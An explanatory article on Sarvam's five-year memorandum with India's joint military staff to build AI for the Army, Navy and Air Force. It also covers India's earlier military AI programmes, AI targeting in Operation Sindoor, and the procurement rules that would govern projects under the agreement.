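# Sarvam's five-year agreement to build AI for India's armed forces

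## What did Sarvam and India's joint military staff agree?

On 27 October 2026 Sarvam, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Bengaluru, announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), the joint staff of India's Army, Navy and Air Force. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together, usually ahead of any contract. This one runs for five years, and the parties mean to start separate AI projects under it for any of the three services. It also covers the joint, tri-service and integrated organisations under HQ IDS, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026).

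Most public information about the memorandum comes from a statement by HQ IDS and a press release by Sarvam, which several news outlets reworked that day. Neither party appears to have published the text, so outsiders cannot check the parties' summaries against it, and small differences in wording between outlets sometimes matter.

### Sarvam

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023, according to Republic World's *Sarvam Becomes India's Newest AI Unicorn After $234 Million Funding Round*. Both came from AI4Bharat, a project on AI for Indian languages at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India’s newest AI unicorn with a $234m round*. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, defines an AI model as a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to recognise patterns, make predictions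 or produce new content. It lists a Sarvam model that reads text aloud in 11 Indian languages, one that transcribes speech in all 22 languages on the constitution's official list, including telephone-quality audio and mixed-language speech, and one that reads documents.

Earlier in 2026, Sarvam also released two language models that it had trained from scratch in India. One has 105 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and the other has 30 billion. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone may download the trained parameters and run the models. The larger, Sarvam 105B, is the only model Sarvam named when it announced the memorandum.

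Well before its agreement with the armed forces, Sarvam was the first startup that the IndiaAI Mission, the national government's AI programme, selected to build a "sovereign" model, one that India develops for itself, according to Government of Goa's *Goa AI Mission 2027 Attracts Support from Sarvam AI*. Investors put $41 million into the company in December 2023, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI Firm Sarvam Turns Unicorn After USD 234M Series B Funding*. In June 2026 it raised another $234 million, the first part of a planned $300 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. HCLTech, a large Indian IT services firm, supplied $150 million of that. Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026) earmarks the money for computing power and for research on a next model, and lists the model's uses as coding, cybersecurity and tasks that take many steps, but not defence.

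Chanakya, Sarvam's separate division for defence work, is to carry out the projects under the memorandum. Sarvam launched it in March 2026 for institutions that put reliability and security first, and said the company had already spent a year quietly building systems for such institutions, according to Firstpost's *Sarvam AI launches ‘Chanakya’ vertical for secure, mission-critical AI* (2026). Sarvam calls the division "firewalled", which presumably means that its staff, data or systems are kept apart from the rest of the company, but the October announcement doesn't explain the word.

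### HQ IDS

The joint staff is about two decades older than Sarvam and spent most of that time without the chief it was meant to serve. In 2001 a group of government ministers recommended that India appoint a Chief of Defence Staff, one officer with authority to coordinate the three services. The government put off the appointment but created the staff anyway. *Embracing Reform*, Manoj Joshi's chapter in the Hoover Institution's survey of India, describes a set of joint bodies from those years that all needed a Chief of Defence Staff to lead them. A second committee backed a similar post under another name in 2012, but little came of it.

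Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in August 2019 that India would have a Chief of Defence Staff, and the cabinet's security committee approved the post that December. The chief is also secretary of the Department of Military Affairs, which the government created at the same time, and so holds a civil service post as well as a military one. HQ IDS is part of the Ministry of Defence, so some outlets describe the memorandum as an agreement with the ministry, although the joint staff signed it.

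Neither party has explained in detail why a joint staff signed the agreement rather than a single service, but the layout of the Indian military suggests a reason. Joshi counts fourteen geographical commands, three functional commands and two that serve all the forces. The geographical commands differ between the services. The Army runs its eastern command from Kolkata, the Navy runs its own from Visakhapatnam, some 900 kilometres away by road, and the Air Force runs a third from Shillong, more than 1,000 kilometres from Kolkata. Joshi writes that the higher command system encouraged commanders to work in silos, each within a single service.

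A service that buys AI on its own will tend to get a system fitted to its own data and networks. The Army acted alone in January 2026, when it signed a memorandum with the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru for an AI system to deal with challenges in the "digital information landscape" (News On AIR, *Indian Army signs MoU with IISc Bengaluru to develop indigenous AI system*, 2026). An agreement through HQ IDS at least gives all three services one supplier and one set of models to start from. That may be why the agreement was made through HQ IDS, an inference that fits the emphasis on sharing in Sarvam's release.

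It is harder to judge how much HQ IDS can do in this role. Business Standard describes the role as "facilitating the engagement", which suggests a go-between. It is unclear from the phrase who picks the projects, who pays for them, and whether HQ IDS could require a reluctant service to use what Sarvam builds.

The extension to "joint, tri-service and integrated organisations" is just as loosely defined. The reforms of the early 2000s created several bodies that might fit part of that description, including a defence intelligence agency, a command for the Andaman and Nicobar Islands and the Strategic Forces Command, which handles India's nuclear arsenal. The public accounts name none of them, and the phrase alone is weak evidence that the memorandum covers the nuclear command.

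### The announced terms

Sarvam is to design, develop and deploy AI applications, and then provide technical support. An application here is software that contains one or more AI models and is used by a soldier, analyst or instructor. Deployment means getting that software to run on the services' machines with real users, so the stated aim goes further than a research partnership, which can end with a prototype and a paper. Support matters more for AI than for much other software because a model that has learned to recognise last year's vehicles or report formats may do worse when either changes, and someone then has to retrain it.

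The applications are to serve operations, training and decision support. Decision support is software that gathers, ranks or drafts information and options for a person who decides. An example would be a program that reads a night's patrol reports and puts the five most urgent at the top of an officer's screen. "Operations" is by far the broadest of the three categories, and no one has publicly defined it more narrowly.

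The work is to cover several projects across the three services. Business Standard describes the work in the future tense, while IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), a news agency's version of the company release, uses the present tense. The two reports leave unclear whether any project had begun by the time of the announcement.

Under the memorandum the services get access to the same underlying technology, which Sarvam divides into several parts:

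- Foundation models are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The same model might summarise a report, translate a message and answer questions about a maintenance manual.
- "Agentic infrastructure" is software for running AI agents. An agent is a model that plans and carries out several steps, using software tools, towards a set goal. Where a chatbot would answer a question about spare parts, an agent could check the stock at three depots and fill in the request form.
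- Geospatial and perception systems deal with the physical world. Geospatial software works with maps, satellite images and positions. Perception software turns the output of a camera, radar or other sensor into a statement of what is there.

Only the foundation models have a named product, Sarvam 105B. Neither Business Standard nor IANS names a geospatial or perception product, and those may be the parts that the armed forces want most. Business Today (2026), drawing on another paper's report, wrote in April 2026 that a defence centre of excellence saw military needs as going well beyond language models. The centre mainly required industrial-scale data processing for command, communications, intelligence and surveillance, partly to speed up targeting. No public source links the centre to the memorandum, though its requirements overlap a good deal with the list that Sarvam published six months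 later.

The services are meant to share experience as well. According to IANS, doctrine (a military's settled teaching on how to fight) and lessons from one service's projects "can then feed the next". For example, if a Navy project showed that the model misreads a common abbreviation in signals traffic, Sarvam could correct the shared model, and an Army project that started a year later would avoid the error. The idea is attractive, but it depends on HQ IDS more than any other term does, because Sarvam cannot make one service show its mistakes to another. The word "can" is only a weak commitment, and the accounts do not mention rules for passing data between services.

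Business Standard reports that Sarvam and HQ IDS will take up "projects of critical importance", including an "AI fabric" that connects elements of India's defence capabilities. IANS's account doesn't mention the fabric. In computing, a fabric is a layer that lets many separate systems exchange data and requests. A modest version would let an analyst search Army, Navy and Air Force databases with one question. A far more ambitious version would link sensors, command posts and weapons. The public description fits either, so it is hard to treat the fabric as a defined project, though it is the closest thing to one that anyone has named.

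Finally, the AI layer is to be "built in India" and run on sovereign infrastructure, meaning computers, networks and data centres under Indian control. The announcement does not specify whether this would be an Indian company's commercial cloud, a data centre that the ministry owns, or an air-gapped installation, which has no physical connection to the internet or other outside networks.

Sarvam has been more specific about a separate memorandum with the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body that builds supercomputers. That partnership will start with running Sarvam's software on C-DAC's machines. "Sovereign AI is only as sovereign as the hardware it runs on," Raghavan said of that agreement. It is unknown whether the armed forces' systems would use the same machines.

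The emphasis on building at home follows a much older policy. Joshi writes that India has long been one of the world's major arms importers, and that since 2019 its government has banned imports of many defence products and rewritten its buying rules to favour Indian industry. In its release, Sarvam extends the case for domestic production to AI, which it says is becoming as important to military strength as the ships, aircraft and vehicles that carry it.

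### Targeting and knowledge management

The most sensitive part of Sarvam's release is its list of focus areas, which include target acquisition, decision support and the fusion of data along what it calls the sensor-to-shooter loop. A proviso follows: "human oversight retained on operational decisions".

An example helps explain the military terms. A drone's camera picks up a vehicle near a border road, a radar tracks something moving in the same area, and a patrol reports engine noise. Data fusion combines these reports so that an officer sees one vehicle, supported by three pieces of evidence, instead of three unexplained dots on a map. Target acquisition means detecting the vehicle, identifying it and locating it precisely enough to engage it. An officer then decides whether to fire, a gun crew fires, and the drone passes over again to check the result. The sensor-to-shooter loop is this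 whole process, from the first detection to the final check.

In the release, human oversight means that people keep authority over operational decisions. Sarvam does not say at which stages a person must act, or how much time and information they must have. The wording suggests that the agreement does not cover lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Neither IANS nor Business Standard mentions such weapons.

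The military's account, reported in Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026), lists the areas of collaboration as AI applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support, and does not mention targets or shooters. Knowledge management means organising the information in an institution's manuals, reports and files so that people can find it. The newspaper also reports that HQ IDS said the partnership would focus on "secure, sovereign and scalable" capabilities.

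The absence of target acquisition from the newspaper's list is too little evidence to conclude that Sarvam is advertising a role in warfare while the officers prefer to talk about administrative uses. The list is a one-sentence summary introduced by the word "include", so it may be incomplete. Two of its items, AI applications and decision support, are also broad enough to cover target acquisition. A fuller statement from HQ IDS or the ministry might mention targeting or rule it out, and either would be better evidence than an omission from a summary.

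The company's release is also less definite than most of the coverage suggested. In IANS's version, the memorandum "advances the Ministry of Defence's direction on military AI", and the list of focus areas follows immediately. These could be the focus areas of the memorandum or of the ministry's general policy, which the memorandum is meant to support. Business Standard shortened the passage to "the focus areas include", which hides the ambiguity. If the list belongs to the ministry's policy, the parties may not have agreed on any targeting work.

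The broader reading is probably safer to plan around. Sarvam included target acquisition in its own announcement of the agreement, and a company that wanted no part in such work would have had good reason to leave it out. This is some evidence of what Sarvam is offering, but not of what HQ IDS has asked for.

Research and knowledge management appear only in the HQ IDS list and are the items closest to what Sarvam already sells. Searching manuals and summarising files in several Indian languages would be routine for a company with its products. The first projects may well be of this kind, but no one has announced them.

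### The five-year term and events since October

The five-year figure comes from only one news agency, the Press Trust of India (PTI). Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) carry the same PTI report, so they are not independent sources. PTI gives the figure in its own opening sentence, but the passage it quotes from the company's release does not include it. IANS, another agency, worked from the release on the same day and gives no term. Nothing public contradicts the figure, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

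PTI reported that Sarvam announced the agreement on Tuesday 27 October. The signing date is a little less certain. Rediff's summary above the same report has the company signing it that day, which may well be right, but the signing may have come earlier.

As of early December 2026, the text of the memorandum does not appear to be public, nor does a value, a timetable or a list of first projects. The agreement lasts five years, but without a timetable it is unclear when soldiers might use anything built under it.

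Neither Sarvam nor HQ IDS appears to have announced a project under the memorandum since they made it public. On 12 November an outside commentary, Hindustan Times' *Enabling AI to win India's wars* (2026), raised questions, "some tactical, some strategic and some technical".

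## What military AI did India already have?

India's defence ministry had been trying to organise military AI for more than eight years when Sarvam announced the memorandum. Its plan included a common technical base for the three services almost from the start, but the services kept building separately. By 2026 they had dozens of AI projects, including several tools that the Army says it used in combat, but few that clearly worked across all three services.

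### The council and the agency of 2019

In February 2018 the Ministry of Defence set up a task force on AI under N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, which controls the Tata business group. A year later the ministry acted on the task force's advice with a four-page order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), which created two bodies.

The first, the Defence AI Council, sets policy. The defence minister chairs it, and the members include the three service chiefs and the head of HQ IDS. Under the order, it meets at least twice a year, gives guidance on problems with sharing data, and reviews whether the military's uses of AI are ethical and safe.

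The Defence AI Project Agency, headed by the ministry's secretary for defence production, has the more practical job. The services and HQ IDS both have seats on it. The agency reviews which proposed uses of AI should come first, ties funding to milestones, and is supposed to adopt a "preferred technology stack" for the whole defence establishment. A stack is the layers developers build an application on, from computers and data stores up to models and programming tools. If all three services used the same stack, the Army could use a Navy program with fairly small changes.

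That is close to the shared models and software that IANS reported Sarvam is now offering. It is hard to tell from public documents whether the agency ever settled on a stack of its own, or how Sarvam's would relate to it.

The order's funding was modest, and the ministry divided it in a way that probably worked against a common base. Each of the three services was to set aside Rs 100 crore (1 billion rupees, then about $14 million) a year for five years, and the agency was to get the same amount, for a total of Rs 400 crore a year. The task force had recommended Rs 1,000 crore, according to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. Three quarters of the Rs 400 crore was in the services' own budgets, where each could spend it on its own needs.

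### The laboratories and the services' own programmes

The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm, does much of the government's research. It had three laboratories dedicated to AI by August 2022, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). The best known is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bengaluru. In 2019 a minister told parliament that the centre had Rs 73.9 crore for AI to help analysts collate signals intelligence (intercepted radio and radar emissions), according to Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019). State-owned arms companies had listed 70 AI projects by 2022 and finished 40 of them. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee confirmed that DRDO and these companies are also researching lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to *Defence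 Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Ikigai Law.

The services have their own programmes on top of this. The Army alone has several centres:

- Its telecommunication college in Madhya Pradesh has an AI centre that oversees more than 140 "deployments" of new technology, by the count of OpenGov Asia.
- An AI research and incubation centre opened in Bengaluru in December 2024.
- Its information systems directorate was setting up an AI laboratory in 2025, with instructions to coordinate with the Navy and Air Force, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Indian Army's AI Roadmap*.
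- Its wargaming centre released three decision-support programs in February 2026. One of them automates the study of ground, weather and enemy that officers make before an operation (DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026)).

In Majumdar's *Indian Navy looks to bolster AI, ML capabilities*, a Navy spokesperson said the service had around 30 AI projects, from translation to inventory management, and was reorganising its data for use in them. The Air Force has a unit for automation and AI that was developing campaign-planning software in 2022. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the Air Force has also developed programs that identify enemy aircraft and predict their next moves.

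Officials admit that this has produced a patchwork of systems. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems directorate until 2025, said that the Army was developing a single AI platform for operations, intelligence, logistics and training. He said it would "replace fragmented systems" and let the Army put a validated AI application into use within 24 hours, The Statesman reported. Joshi makes the wider complaint that the Army, Navy and Air Force have yet to integrate fully, and that AI models cannot cross-reference information without data from all three. If the Navy is tracking an unidentified ship and an Air Force aircraft picks up a radar signal from the same patch of sea, a model that sees only one of these reports cannot connect them.

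The separation isn't total. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that the Army's infrastructure lets the Navy and Air Force use the same data, although that doesn't show how much they use it.

A shared framework could address the patchwork by giving the services common models and by helping them share data. The memorandum is much clearer about the models, which would spare each service the cost of building or buying its own. Common models alone would not get the Navy's ship reports to the Air Force. That requires connected networks and commanders who agree to share.

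### What some of the systems do

EKAM, a set of AI tools on an air-gapped private cloud, is the Army system that most resembles what Sarvam sells. Users can type a question or supply a document and get an answer, a summary, a translation or a draft presentation, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army Showcases Dual-Use AI Technologies at India AI Summit* (2026). One of the tools, Jigyasa, lets commanders question the Army's doctrine and operational data. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and a language model uses them to write the answer. Another tool, Darpan, pulls the main points out of long files. The details about both tools come from Organiser's *Digitalisation 3.0 and the rise of an AI-ready Indian Army* (2025), an admiring piece in a partisan weekly, so they are better evidence of the tools'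 purpose than of their performance.

Neuralix, a startup in Karnataka, appears to have made EKAM. The Defense Post's *Neuralix AI Fires Up India's Military Tech Revolution With Homegrown Defense AI* describes a platform that the company built around an Indian language model designed for defence work, under the same ministry scheme as EKAM. In October 2025, Sahni promised a military language model within six months. EKAM may be that model, but none of these accounts connects the two.

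Less is known about the Combat Information Decision Support System, which the Army was still developing in mid-2025. It is meant to take in reports from across the battlefield and give commanders a current picture, help with tactical plans, and predictions of threats. A related project would merge readings from sensors on the ground, in the air and in orbit. The fullest public description seems to be PWOnlyIAS's *Indian Army AI Roadmap 2026-27* (2025), a study note for civil-service examination candidates, which gives the first word of the system's name as "Combat" in one place and "Command" in another. The note doesn't specify which sensors feed the system or which headquarters would get it first. On paper, the system is the closest thing the Army has to the decision support and data fusion in Sarvam's announcement, but it is unclear whether Sarvam's models would become part of it or compete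 with it.

The Navy's TRIDENT-SAMUDRA does a similar job at sea. It combines data from satellites, coastal radars, underwater sensors and ships, flags suspicious behaviour, and shows the Navy and coast guard a single picture, according to NextGen Defense. Blurgs Innovations, an Indian company, helped to develop it. It could plausibly pick out, from several hundred fishing boats, the one that has stopped reporting its position and is drifting towards a naval base. Sailors used to look for such behaviour by watching screens and comparing sources by hand. The number of false alerts is not public, but it matters a great deal because a watch officer who gets fifty a night will stop reading them.

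Antarbhashi is a Navy tool for translating between languages during operations, and Ikigai Law gives few other details. A Navy requirement on iDEX, a government innovation site, may show what the service wanted. *Offline Natural Language Processing Based Near Real Time Multilingual Language Translation System* calls for software that works without a connection, translates in near real time, and has learned naval vocabulary. A ship may have to stay off outside networks, and "bearing" on board usually means a direction, not a machine part. Antarbhashi could be the result of that request, though the names don't match and no source links them.

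The fifth case is an AI laboratory for the Army, which the Bengaluru company CoRover announced on 26 February 2026. CoRover said it would set up the laboratory around BharatGPT, its own language model, which accepts text, voice and video. Soldiers are to learn there how to build AI agents and then use them for routine procedures, communication and knowledge management, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army Selects CoRover.ai to Build Sovereign AI Lab Powered by BharatGPT* (2026). The article is in the company's own words and gives no contract value or results. It also names the customer as the "Indian Army's Department of Military Affairs", which is odd because that department belongs to the defence ministry and serves all three forces. If the department is the customer, the laboratory might be open to the Navy and Air Force too.

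These systems overlap a good deal. EKAM and Antarbhashi both translate. The Army has one Indian language model in EKAM and another in the CoRover laboratory, and the memorandum gives it access to a third. Some of this duplication may be sensible, since a translator that handles naval terms is useful and a second supplier gives the Army some bargaining power. But using models from three companies also requires three sets of security checks and three retraining schedules, and an agent a soldier builds on one model may not work on another.

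### The count of 75 projects

Ikigai Law wrote in April 2026 that more than 75 AI projects were active across the services. It doesn't list them, and the figure doesn't seem to have an official source.

The number dates back to July 2022, when the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products at a ministry exhibition. They came from state-owned companies, private firms, universities and the armed forces, and included software for analysing drone footage and an unmanned vehicle that finds and marks mines, according to Analytics India Magazine's *75 massive tools launched at AI Defence Exhibition*. The total may have been linked to the 75th anniversary of independence, which India was about to celebrate. The defence secretary said at the time that more than 100 further projects were under way, Business Standard reported.

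The 2026 figure of 75 active projects is probably a misreport of the 75 products launched in 2022. The true number could easily be higher. The Navy's 30 projects, the Army college's 140 deployments and the state companies' 70 projects add up to far more than 75, but they date from different years, probably overlap, and count different things. None of these figures measures how many systems soldiers use every week.

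### Operation Sindoor

The most specific claims about Indian military AI concern Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan and the fighting that followed on 7–10 May 2025. Nearly all of these claims come from a briefing Sahni gave reporters in New Delhi on 6 October 2025. Several outlets covered the briefing, and their agreement confirms what he said but doesn't show that his claims were true.

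By his account the Army used about 23 applications to assemble one picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. A system called Trinetra supplied this common picture. AI merged the data from different sensors, and small language models helped collate and analyse it. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that officers used the results to assess threats and review the previous three hours of fighting. The software also produced heat maps at the joint control centre to help decide where to send resources first. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, Sahni said that the tools had shortened the time between finding a target and striking it, and that humans stayed "in the loop" throughout.

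The main targeting tool was the Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System. Military radars and radios can be detected when they transmit, and each type has a recognisable signature. Over 26 years, Indian agencies and the armed services had recorded these signals, the equipment's movements, and the Pakistani unit it belonged to. The Army trained a model on these records and combined it with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites. The system gave the likely position of a particular gun or missile unit, which an officer could decide to attack.

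The Tribune's report of the briefing states that the 26 years of data covered radio emissions and frequency signatures, and Rediff's quotes Sahni listing the adversary's sensors, their frequencies and their units. Some later reports contradict this by describing the records as weather data. For example, Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) describes AI-enabled meteorological systems analysing "26 years of weather data".

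The weather tool was a separate program, called Anuman in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. The Army developed it with the India Meteorological Department. It uses weather data to forecast wind and other conditions up to 200 kilometres beyond the border, so that gunners can correct their aim at long range, where wind pushes a shell further off course. Reports from the same briefing differ on how far ahead it forecasts, with Rediff giving 72 hours and ThePrint 48.

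ThePrint also quotes Sahni as claiming that the targeting system was 94 percent accurate in locating equipment such as guns and missile units, while Rediff quotes him as saying "over 90 per cent". Both figures are hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy. If there were 200 guns near the border and the system gave positions for 50 of them, 47 correctly, it could be called 94 percent accurate even though it gave no position for the other 150. The figure could also depend on whether a correct position means within ten metres or within a kilometre, and on who checked. The Army doesn't appear to have published these details. When a reporter asked whether AI had located enemy infantry, Sahni answered more carefully, referring to "reasonably assured models" along with satellite tracking and live feeds.

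The description of how the system works is believable, because matching emissions to a library of known equipment is an old intelligence technique and a model could learn useful patterns from 26 years of records. The accuracy figure, however, remains an official claim. Another official claim came at a summit in February 2026, when a general said that predictive AI had helped the Army counter Chinese troops at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Joshi notes that before that statement, the usual assumption was that the United States had warned India.

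The Army was already using AI for target acquisition and data fusion during Operation Sindoor, and no one has disclosed any involvement by Sarvam. Both are among the focus areas in Sarvam's release on the memorandum. The company would be joining work that the Army believes it does well, using records that the Army and the intelligence agencies hold and Sarvam presumably doesn't.

### Defence Forces Vision 2047

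On 10 March 2026, seven months before the memorandum became public, Singh released *Defence Forces Vision 2047*, HQ IDS's roadmap for the period up to the centenary of India's independence. According to Ikigai Law, it describes warfare as moving from network-centric to data-centric and eventually to "intelligence-centric" forms. Network-centric warfare mainly involves linking units so that they can share what they see. A data-centric force also stores what it collects in a form that any authorised program can search and combine, so that reports remain useful long after they are first read. In the last stage, AI would do much more of the interpreting. Two weeks before the roadmap's release, General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, had urged the forces to move from network-centric operations towards "Intelligent Warfare" (DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026)).

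The roadmap proposes new organisations for the purpose, including a Data Force, a Defence Geo-Spatial Agency and a joint headquarters. Its first phase lasts until 2030 and concentrates on restructuring and network-centric operations. The second, which ends in 2040, focuses on home-grown capability for data-centric warfare, and the third ends in 2047. A five-year agreement announced in October 2026 would expire in about October 2031. Most of it therefore falls in the first phase, when the forces will still be connecting their networks on the joint staff's own schedule, so Sarvam may have to deliver shared AI before the shared data is available.

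Critics of the roadmap say it restates goals, such as jointness, self-reliance and modern technology, that two decades of reforms have set but not achieved. The criticism has some merit on AI, because the 2019 order already called for common technology and guidance on sharing data. The proposed Data Force looks new, but HQ IDS offers the roadmap as a guideline and concedes that several of its goals are aspirational and need higher approval, in some cases from the cabinet's security committee. The memorandum is more concrete than the roadmap because it has a named supplier and a term.

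### The proposed Rs 300 crore centre

Sarvam was in talks with the ministry well before October. In April 2026 The Economic Times reported that the company and other Indian AI developers were in advanced discussions about a defence AI centre of excellence worth Rs 300 crore, or about $33 million. The story, extracted in Telecomlive's *Art of AI war*, relied on unnamed officials. The centre was to house several units that would train AI on Indian data, including the country's terrain and climate, for surveillance, reconnaissance and decision support. Business Today attributes to this same centre the view that its needs went well beyond language models. The centre did not yet exist, so that view presumably came from the people planning it.

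The sum was less than the services and the project agency combined were to receive each year under the 2019 order.

In May, the ministry was still discussing how to fit Indian models into its existing systems, officials told Priyadarshini (2026) in *India Eyes Homegrown AI for Defence*. It was talking with Sarvam and with BharatGen, a government-backed developer of Indian-language models. One official wanted "an Indian version of Palantir as soon as possible", referring to the American company whose software combines battlefield data for the US military. Another said that India needed its own foundation model "even if we are still behind the curve".

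There seems to have been no public announcement since then that the ministry approved, funded, opened or dropped the centre. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned company, does have an AI centre of excellence in Pune, but Singh inaugurated it in February 2026, two months before the reports of the talks (Aviation & Defence Universe's *Hon'ble Raksha Mantri Inaugurates Centre of Excellence for AI in BEL* (2026)). The memorandum may have grown out of the discussions about the Rs 300 crore centre, or it may have replaced the centre. It may also be a separate arrangement with the joint staff, with the ministry still planning the centre. The timing and the overlap in subject matter fit all three possibilities. The announcement of the memorandum does not mention BharatGen, which was part of the talks in May.

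## How would the memorandum become a working system?

Sarvam and the armed forces will probably need a further agreement for each project before Sarvam can install software and bill for it, because a memorandum of understanding seldom includes a purchase. Purchases come later, under the defence ministry's buying rules, which already have a chapter covering AI.

### What a memorandum does

In Indian government practice, a memorandum usually lets officials brief a company's engineers, often under a duty of confidentiality, and leaves the government free to buy nothing. But Indian courts look at what a document promises, not just its title, so a memorandum with a firm price and delivery date could amount to a contract. Article 299 of the constitution also requires the national government's contracts to be made in the President's name and signed by someone with the authority to do so. Without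 the text of Sarvam's memorandum, outsiders can't tell whether any of its terms are binding, though the lack of an announced value suggests that it doesn't commit the ministry to a purchase.

A purchase contract would state what Sarvam must deliver, the deadline, the price and the penalty for late delivery. A framework contract fixes prices and conditions once, and the customer then places orders under it for several years. A development grant pays a company to make something new, with no guarantee that anyone will buy it. From the public descriptions, the memorandum looks most like a framework contract without the prices. The missing prices matter because an armed service that wants a project would still have to settle the cost and probably hold a competition.

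The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Procedure 2020* (2020) gives memoranda a more modest use. Under its chapter on software and AI, a headquarters may sign one with outside experts or consultancy firms, selected by due process, that help it work out what to buy. Sarvam could do useful work of this kind, but it would then be helping to write the requirements for software that it hopes to sell. The procedure addresses a similar conflict at DRDO. When a DRDO laboratory is developing a system, the DRDO member of the planning team must come from a different laboratory.

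There seems to be no public record of what resulted from HQ IDS's earlier memoranda with companies, so it is hard to say how often one leads to a purchase. The Army's January 2026 memorandum with the Indian Institute of Science is a poor guide because it is less than a year old and the partner is a research institute.

### Which rules apply

The 2020 procedure covers purchases from the capital budget, which pays for long-lasting assets. It counts HQ IDS as a service headquarters, like those of the Army, Navy, Air Force and coast guard, so HQ IDS could sponsor its own project instead of remaining a go-between. But HQ IDS can't use the memorandum to avoid the procedure. A headquarters that wants to spend capital money outside the procedure needs case-by-case approval from the Defence Acquisition Council, which the defence minister chairs.

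Smaller or recurring purchases can come out of the revenue budget, which pays for day-to-day operations. Such purchases follow a separate Defence Procurement Manual, in force since 1 November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. In June 2026 the ministry raised the sums that service chiefs and field commanders can approve for them, doubling the sums in several categories, as Business Standard's *Beyond financial powers* (2026) reports.

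A replacement for the 2020 procedure does not appear to be in force yet, though the evidence is indirect. The ministry published a draft on 10 February 2026, with a notice that it would replace the existing rules "once approved", according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Inviting comments on the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP) 2026* (2026). The Press Information Bureau's *The Defence Decade* (2026) still listed it as a draft on 17 June. On 10 November, Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) described the 2020 procedure as the one that "governs" military procurement. A project that begins in 2027 could still fall under the new rules.

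### A search tool for one headquarters

Suppose HQ IDS wants its officers to be able to query 200,000 manuals, reports and files on a closed network. Nobody has announced such a project, but it is a plausible first one because knowledge management is on the joint staff's list of areas.

If the money came from the capital budget, the work would begin with a planning team from the office that wants the tool and the office that will buy it. The team would list what the tool must do, which older systems it must connect to, and its security risks. It would also define two early versions. The first, which the procedure calls a minimum viable product, has just enough features for users to try it and report problems. It might search one department's English manuals for ten officers. The second, a minimum viable capability release, has to be good enough for real work. It might cover every file and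 hide secret ones from officers without clearance.

HQ IDS could then ask companies what they can offer. A company that doesn't reply may still bid later.

The next step is the Acceptance of Necessity, which Governance Now's *Capital acquisition proposals worth Rs 1.10 lakh crore for defence forces cleared* (2026) defines as "in-principle administrative approval". The authorities agree that the forces need something, but no company has a contract yet. The Defence Acquisition Council gave this approval in September 2026 to proposals worth about Rs 1.1 trillion, or roughly $12 billion, but a lower authority would probably decide on a search tool. HQ IDS's application would have to include plans for testing the software and supporting it throughout its life, as well as a strategy for intellectual property. It would also have to show how the supplier could demonstrate the early versions within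 12 to 18 months of the contract's start.

The same application determines the buying category. The procedure gives top priority to products that an Indian company has designed, developed and made, with at least 50 percent Indian content by cost. Indian citizens or Indian-controlled companies must also own more than half of the supplier. Sarvam has sold shares to outside investors in at least two rounds, so its eligibility would depend on who owns those shares.

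Hardware could be a bigger obstacle than ownership. If the tool cost Rs 10 crore and Rs 6 crore of that went on imported servers, Indian content could not exceed 40 percent, and the project would miss the top category. It would also fall outside the AI chapter, which applies when software makes up more than half of the estimated value. Running the tool on servers that HQ IDS already owns would avoid both problems, and the procedure encourages this where feasible.

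HQ IDS would then invite bids. The procedure allows for cases with a single vendor from the start, and HQ IDS might argue that only Sarvam can do the job. That would be hard to argue for document search, because the Army's EKAM already answers questions from stored documents, and its apparent maker, Neuralix, could presumably bid, as could CoRover. The case for Sarvam alone would be stronger if the project built on something it had already installed.

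A technical committee would check the bids on paper. For software, the usual trial is a "no cost, no commitment" proof of concept, in which the company pays for its own demonstration and the military owes it nothing afterwards. Bidders must also agree to a security audit of their source code to look for backdoors. Tests of whether a model is trustworthy are separate. The next steps are price bids, negotiation, approval of the money and a signed contract.

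The rule's 12 to 18 months begin only when the contract takes effect. The earlier steps could easily take one to two years, though that is an assumption. If HQ IDS began in January 2027, it would sign the contract between January 2028 and January 2029 and see an early version between January 2029 and July 2030. That would leave roughly 15 to 33 months before the memorandum expires in about October 2031. The model that Sarvam demonstrated in its bid would also be old by then. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) makes a similar complaint about AI hardware, which can already be outdated when it arrives if deliveries are late.

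Ukraine now takes an average of 18 months to acquire a new military capability, down from about 11 years before the 2022 invasion, according to an American think tank's figures cited in Business Standard. India's rules allow up to 18 months between the contract and the first version alone.

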